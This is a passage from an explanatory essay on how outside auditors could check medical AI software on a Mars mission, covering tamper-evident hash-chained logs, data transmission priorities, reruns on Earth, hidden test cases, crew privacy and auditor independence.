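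| Outcome | Infection unconfirmed after seven days | To measure calibration |

Details of the equipment are easy to leave out, but *Machine Learning for Health* warns that missing information, such as the type of measuring device, often prevents auditors from finding out why a model did worse. Settings also matter, since Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, lists software upgrades, database corruption and rules accidentally switched on or off among the causes of errors in decision-support software.

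An auditor needs a record of the crew's decision because the same bad outcome can have different causes. If the crew gave the wrong drug on the model's advice, the auditor should examine both the model and the crew's trust in it. Retraining the model would not help if it advised the right drug and the crew ignored it. The record would also let the auditor separate treated from untreated patients.

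The software should save each prediction before displaying it, so that the crew can't use the advice without leaving a record. When the outcome becomes known, the crew should add a new entry instead of editing the old one. They should keep an outcome marked as uncertain until it is confirmed, because auditors could otherwise mistake a guess for a fact.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The ship's computer could make changes to the log detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common standard, the fingerprint is always 32 bytes long. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's. The software can use these fingerprints to chain the entries together:

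link n = hash(link n−1, hash(entry n))

If someone changed entry 40 of 100 to make it look as though the model had advised treatment, the fingerprint of entry 40 would change, and so would links 40 to 100. A person who controlled the ship's computer could recalculate those links and hide the change on board. But if the auditor had already received the original link 100, the new one would not match it.

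The ship could send the latest link every day, which would total only about 29 kilobytes over 900 days. Because each link uses only the fingerprint of an entry, the auditor could later check one entry without reading the others. Each entry should also include a random number. Without it, someone could guess the contents of a short entry, such as a positive pregnancy test, and check the guess by calculating its fingerprint.

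A chained log proves only that an entry has not changed since its link reached Earth. The entry could have been false when the crew wrote it, and a headache that nobody reported would not appear in the log. The newest entries are also unprotected until the next link arrives, which could take three weeks when the Sun blocks the signal.

### What to send first

The ship could easily send the numbers in its log, but images would take longer. The table assumes the medical system gets 1% of the 3.1 megabits per second that The Space Review gives for Mars. The file sizes are illustrative.

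| Order | Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latest link in the log | 32 bytes | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | A log entry without images | 2 kilobytes | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Answers to 1,000 reference cases | 10 kilobytes | 3 seconds |
| 4 | One eye scan | 4 megabytes | 17 minutes |
| 5 | One ultrasound video | 500 megabytes | 36 hours |

The ship should send entries about serious illness and suspected faults before routine ones. It could send all its numerical records within a day, and the auditor would then request the images she needed.

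The auditor should choose the cases herself, because if the software sent only its low-confidence cases, she would not see its high-confidence mistakes. She could request every case in which the crew disagreed with the model, plus a random sample of the rest. She should draw the sample after receiving the link that covers those entries, so that nobody could alter a case after learning that she had chosen it.

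For some tests, doctors on Earth could check every result the model had cleared, whereas a hospital with thousands of X-rays can re-read only a sample. The crew's 520 or so weekly eye scans would total roughly 2 gigabytes at the size assumed above, and a specialist spending five minutes on each could re-read them all in about 43 hours.

### Rerunning the advice on Earth

The auditor would keep an identical copy of the ship's system on Earth. To check a piece of advice, she would load the software version recorded in the ship's log, enter the logged inputs and compare the result with the logged answer. If the model was locked, a different answer would mean that the ship's copy was damaged, that it was running another version, or that the log was wrong or incomplete. If the answers matched, the software would be intact, but its advice could still be bad, so doctors would have to judge the case.

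An auditor could confirm that the ship's model was identical to the copy on the ground without downloading it. The computers on the ship and on the ground would each calculate a 32-byte fingerprint of the model's files, and the ship would send its fingerprint for comparison. A faulty or compromised computer could send an old fingerprint, so the ship should also run a few new test cases that the auditor chose that day.

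Language models need a different test because their answers to the same case can vary. The ship could record the random numbers the software used to choose its words, but small differences between computers might still change an answer. The auditor could instead run each case many times on Earth. Suppose two runs of the same version disagree about the diagnosis 5% of the time. One mismatch in ten cases between the ship's and Earth's diagnoses would be unremarkable, but four or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 such tests.

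An adaptive model is even harder to audit, because the auditor would have to start with the launch version and repeat every update in order, using the same data. If her final version had the same fingerprint as the ship's, she would know exactly how the model had reached its present state. This would work only if the ship had sent all the data the model had learned from and the updates ran identically on both computers. Otherwise, the ship would have to send a complete copy of the model after each update.

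An auditor with a copy on Earth could also run experiments that the crew had no time for. In the earlier kidney example, she could enter a lower rate of creatinine production and see whether the estimate fell. In the sepsis case, she could change one symptom at a time to see which ones affected the predicted risk. She could also give the same case to newer models that were too large for the ship's computer, and investigate any disagreement.

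### Test cases the developer has never seen

Even an honest developer who knows the test cases can improve the score without improving the model. If engineers try 20 versions and keep the one that scores best on the reference cases, part of its advantage will be luck.

The auditor should collect some cases that never reach the developer. In the black-box audits that Liu and colleagues describe, auditors usually send cases through a web portal or a similar interface. If the developer runs the portal, the developer can record the cases. It would be safer to install the model on the auditor's own computer, disconnected from the developer's network. The developer could encrypt the weights so that the auditor could run the model but not copy it. Secrecy may be less of an obstacle for NASA's assistant, because its developers started from an open-source model.

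A developer can learn about the hidden cases even from scores. If it learns that version 6 scored better than version 5, it can use that information to choose version 7. To limit this, the auditor could report only whether a version passed and, if it failed, why it was unsafe, and she could replace the cases after several audits. With 300 hidden cases, she could use a new set of 100 in each of three audits, but each result would be less precise than if she used all 300.

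The auditor should choose some difficult cases deliberately, because a random set of 300 patients might include only three with the abnormal bones that the hip-fracture model failed on. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, a review of quality checks in hospitals, describes deliberately including especially challenging cases, altering real data and using synthetic data. For a Mars crew, difficult cases could include a healthy astronaut with swollen optic discs and one whose muscle loss hides kidney disease.

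The auditor could test the instruments in the same way. Before launch, she could pack sealed vials whose concentrations only she knew. During the mission, the crew would analyse a vial she chose and send her the reading. This would test the analyser, the reagent and the person using them, which a rerun on Earth would not. She would need to allow for deterioration during storage, perhaps by keeping matching vials on Earth.

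### From a finding to a suspension

An outside audit would not help a patient who is already in danger. Even an instant reply could take 44 minutes to reach the crew, and a proper investigation would take days. The crew would have to rely on onboard checks and their own judgement.

Even a late audit could protect the next patient. For example, the crew might use one of the ship's two courses of antibiotic because the model overstated a sepsis risk. If the auditor found the error a week later, the crew might avoid wasting the second course.

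Auditors have more time to catch slow drift. Suppose an auditor examines the records once a month and needs a week to analyse them. If a fault began just after one audit and a 21-day blackout then delayed the evidence, the fault might go unreported for about 58 days. At EuroSCORE's average rate of drift, the actual risk for patients with a predicted risk of 10% would fall only to about 9.9% in that time. Monthly audits would be frequent enough for such a slow change, but four patients would have too few illnesses to reveal it, so the auditor would rely mainly on test cases and instruments.

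A faulty update can do its full damage on the first day, so the auditor should test each update before the crew installs it. She should also start an extra audit after any new instrument, unexplained alarm or serious illness, without waiting for the end of the month.

If the auditor found a dangerous fault, she should tell the crew and the agency at the same time, so that no manager could delay the warning. Before launch, the agency and the auditor could agree on when the crew must stop using an estimate. For example, the crew would stop using the sepsis estimate if the model detected fewer than 80 of 100 reference cases, but they could keep using the headache estimate.

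The crew should disable the model themselves, because a command from the auditor on Earth might arrive while someone was using the model in an emergency that began after she sent it. Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of sudden withdrawal against the harm of continued use, and on a ship that comparison depends on what the crew would use instead. The crew should be able to postpone a suspension during an emergency, but they should have to record the reason.

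### Four patients cannot be anonymous

Hospitals can remove patients' names before they share data. According to American College of Radiology guidance, Assess-AI requires no protected health information except the date of the scan. In a crew of four, removing names would do little to hide anyone's identity. If only one member is a woman, her sex identifies her. Even without age or sex, an auditor could recognise someone from an unusually low resting pulse or from an injury that the agency had announced.

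Selection for missions is highly competitive, and Bowers warns that astronauts may see disclosing psychological problems as a threat to future flights. She wants limits on who can see the data and how they can use it. If the crew did not trust those limits, they might hide symptoms, and the auditor's log would be incomplete even if it were perfectly preserved.

The agency could promise the crew confidentiality instead of anonymity. It could give named auditors access under a legal duty of secrecy and exclude them from decisions about flight assignments. The auditors would normally see only fingerprints, predictions and yes-or-no outcomes, and would ask the patient before opening a full record. Their published report would describe the fault but leave out details about the patient.

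Consent would remain a problem. An astronaut might agree to share her data because she feared losing her place on the crew if she refused. If crew members were free to refuse during the flight, one refusal in a crew of four would remove a quarter of the patients from the audit, possibly including the one whose data mattered most. A reasonable compromise would be to require everyone to share the technical data needed to check whether the software was working, and to make access to sensitive notes voluntary. The auditor would then have to state which questions she could not answer.

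### Judging advice without a reference standard

An auditor can reproduce a model's output exactly without knowing whether it is correct. Assess-AI uses the radiologist's report as a substitute for a confirmed diagnosis. If an astronaut has swollen optic discs, a doctor with experience only on Earth could make the same mistake as the model, and the audit would count their agreement as a success.

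Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers can be difficult or impossible to obtain while hospitals are using a model. They suggest using weaker evidence, such as adverse event reports and user feedback, and clearly stating its limits. The auditor could also ask several flight surgeons to assess each case before seeing the model's answer, and allow them to leave it unresolved. If they judged 14 of 20 answers right and 2 wrong, and could not decide about 4, the error rate among those 20 cases would be between 10% and 30%. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give a single figure of 12.5% and hide that uncertainty.

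An auditor can learn many useful things without knowing how disease behaves in space, such as that a file is corrupt, an analyser reads 10% low or an update misses more cases of appendicitis on Earth. More reference data may also become available. Zheng and colleagues mention new efforts to build open repositories of medical data from commercial spaceflight. But these repositories would raise the privacy problem again, because there are still few travellers.

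### An agency that checks itself

NASA might operate the ship, employ the crew and also evaluate the medical software. A flight surgeon who reported a serious fault might then be criticising a system that colleagues had chosen, and astronauts might hesitate to complain to the organisation that decides whether they fly again.

NASA's health and medical authority is separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This protects against pressure to approve a model before a launch date, but everyone involved still works for the same agency. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* accepts that internal teams can carry out audits but cautions that their independence and objectivity may be limited.

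An outside team could come from a university hospital, another country's space agency or the Government Accountability Office, which reviews NASA's large projects for Congress. The agency running the mission should appoint the team and set aside money for its work before launch, for the whole mission. Otherwise the agency could replace an auditor after an unwelcome report. The team should publish its findings, with medical details removed, and the agency should have to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation to suspend a model.

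Finding qualified auditors may be the hardest part. Wojdecka and colleagues report that experts in human spaceflight are scarce worldwide and that it was difficult to find a range of views among them. Most experts on astronauts' kidneys or eyes have probably worked with a space agency, so a strict ban on past connections could produce an independent team that can't recognise a dangerous answer. Instead, a statistician and a hospital doctor with no such connections could lead the audit, advised by a flight surgeon from another agency. The team would disclose every member's past work and publish any disagreements among them.
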